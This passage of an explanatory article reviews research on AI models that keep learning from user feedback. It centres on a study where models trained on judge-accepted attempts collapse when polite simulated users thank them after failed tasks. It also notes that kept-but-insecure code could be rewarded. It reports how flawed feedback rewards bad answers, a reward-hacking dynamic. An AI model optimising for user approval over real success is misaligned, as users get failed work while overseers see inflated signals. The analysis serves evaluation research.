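The last column counts missing evidence, which doesn't prove that a developer did nothing. Companies describe their reinforcement learning more readily than details such as learning-rate schedules. The survey also found no public evidence of established continual learning methods in any of six general-purpose models, including Qwen3 and Llama 4. It did not count release gates or rollback plans, which may be the safeguards that companies use most.

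### A model that learned from its users every night

User feedback is a poor substitute for correct labels. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, describe it as often binary, sparse and occasionally adversarial. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers and projects that had accepted many suggestions before were more likely to accept new ones, so acceptance partly measures habit.

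*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what such errors do over many updates. The study gave small Qwen models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, 30 tasks a day. Each night it trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted, along with recent examples from earlier nights. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some lasting a year, and varied the judge.

Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The table gives average scores out of 100 on tasks outside the training data. An untrained model scored about 14.

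| Who chose the training examples | Day 7 | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 45 | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that read the user's reaction | Not reported | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

The rows combine several experiments, and the last used more realistic simulated users. The year-long result for the true outcome comes from one run, but that run kept its score through nightly updates, so a long series of updates does not have to end in decay. The models that judged themselves learned quickly for about a week and then lost most of their gains.

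Safeguards against forgetting did not fix this. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including one that froze old adapters and added a new one every two days. Scores for all four fell, from between 46 and 53 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14. Replay could not help much either, because it repeated the bad examples along with the good ones.

Polite simulated users caused the most sudden collapses. In one case the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. An early version of the separate judge gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five runs that used this judge collapsed after the model learned from one to three such failures on the first night.

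An improved version first checked whether the user had clearly judged the result. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but had fallen to 9 to 22 by day 60. Only 2–10% of their training examples were failures, so bad examples do not easily explain the decline. These runs learned from about two examples a day, compared with about twenty for the runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp suspects that the shortage of examples is not the whole explanation, because some shorter runs kept their gains with even fewer.

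In WebShop, nearly all the models learned was to finish the purchase. Untrained models bought something in 19% of tasks, compared with 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, but their purchases did not match the requests any better. A model that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. Skills such as programming are much more varied and may decay differently.

In a second test, τ²-bench, the models handled customer service for an airline and a shop. The simulated customers could not see whether the model had changed a booking, so they often thanked it after a failure. As a result, 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

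Correct feedback did not prevent losses there. When the larger model trained only on true successes, its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which the model never practised. About three quarters of the successes it trained on came from airline tasks. This looks like interference from narrow training data, although each result averages only three runs and Kongsilp did not include an untrained model for comparison.

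The study also used only simulated users. Its self-judging models received a second attempt after a failure and an extra kind of training that the models judged by true outcomes did not, which could explain some of the gap between them.

Cursor is in a better position in several ways. Its model is far larger, its batches contain billions of tokens, and its rewards depend partly on whether users keep the code, which is harder to fake than a user's thanks. Large batches average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most users share. If an edit works today but contains a security hole, thousands of programmers may keep it, and training will reward the model for writing similar code.

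### What operators would have to publish

A company such as Cursor could show how well benchmarks predict its results without revealing its data or code. The most useful figures would be the acquisition and forgetting rates on a fixed, private set of old tasks, broken down by subject. The comparison should include the first checkpoint in the series and allow for answers that change by chance.

To interpret those rates, outsiders would need to know how many updates the series contained, when it restarted from a new base model, how much old data each update replayed, and how many checkpoints failed the release gate. The company could measure plasticity by teaching several checkpoints the same unfamiliar task and reporting how many training steps each needed. Experts could also check a sample of the user feedback and estimate how often it rewarded a bad answer.

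An operator could also leave 1% of users on the first checkpoint for three months while the others receive every update. This comparison would measure the total effect of hundreds of updates, whereas an A/B test between neighbouring checkpoints measures the effect of one small update. Users in the 1% group would miss some improvements, and the operator would have to let them leave the group.

Jiang and colleagues want companies and researchers to design benchmarks together, with publishable substitutes for confidential data. They warn that a benchmark can be too simple for its results to apply to real pipelines, or too expensive for most researchers to run. To find out whether a substitute is good enough, at least one operator would have to train two checkpoints on the same week of traffic, one with replay and one without, and publish both forgetting rates. Without that comparison, a low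 rate could be due to replay, the size of the model, or users who keep asking about the same things.
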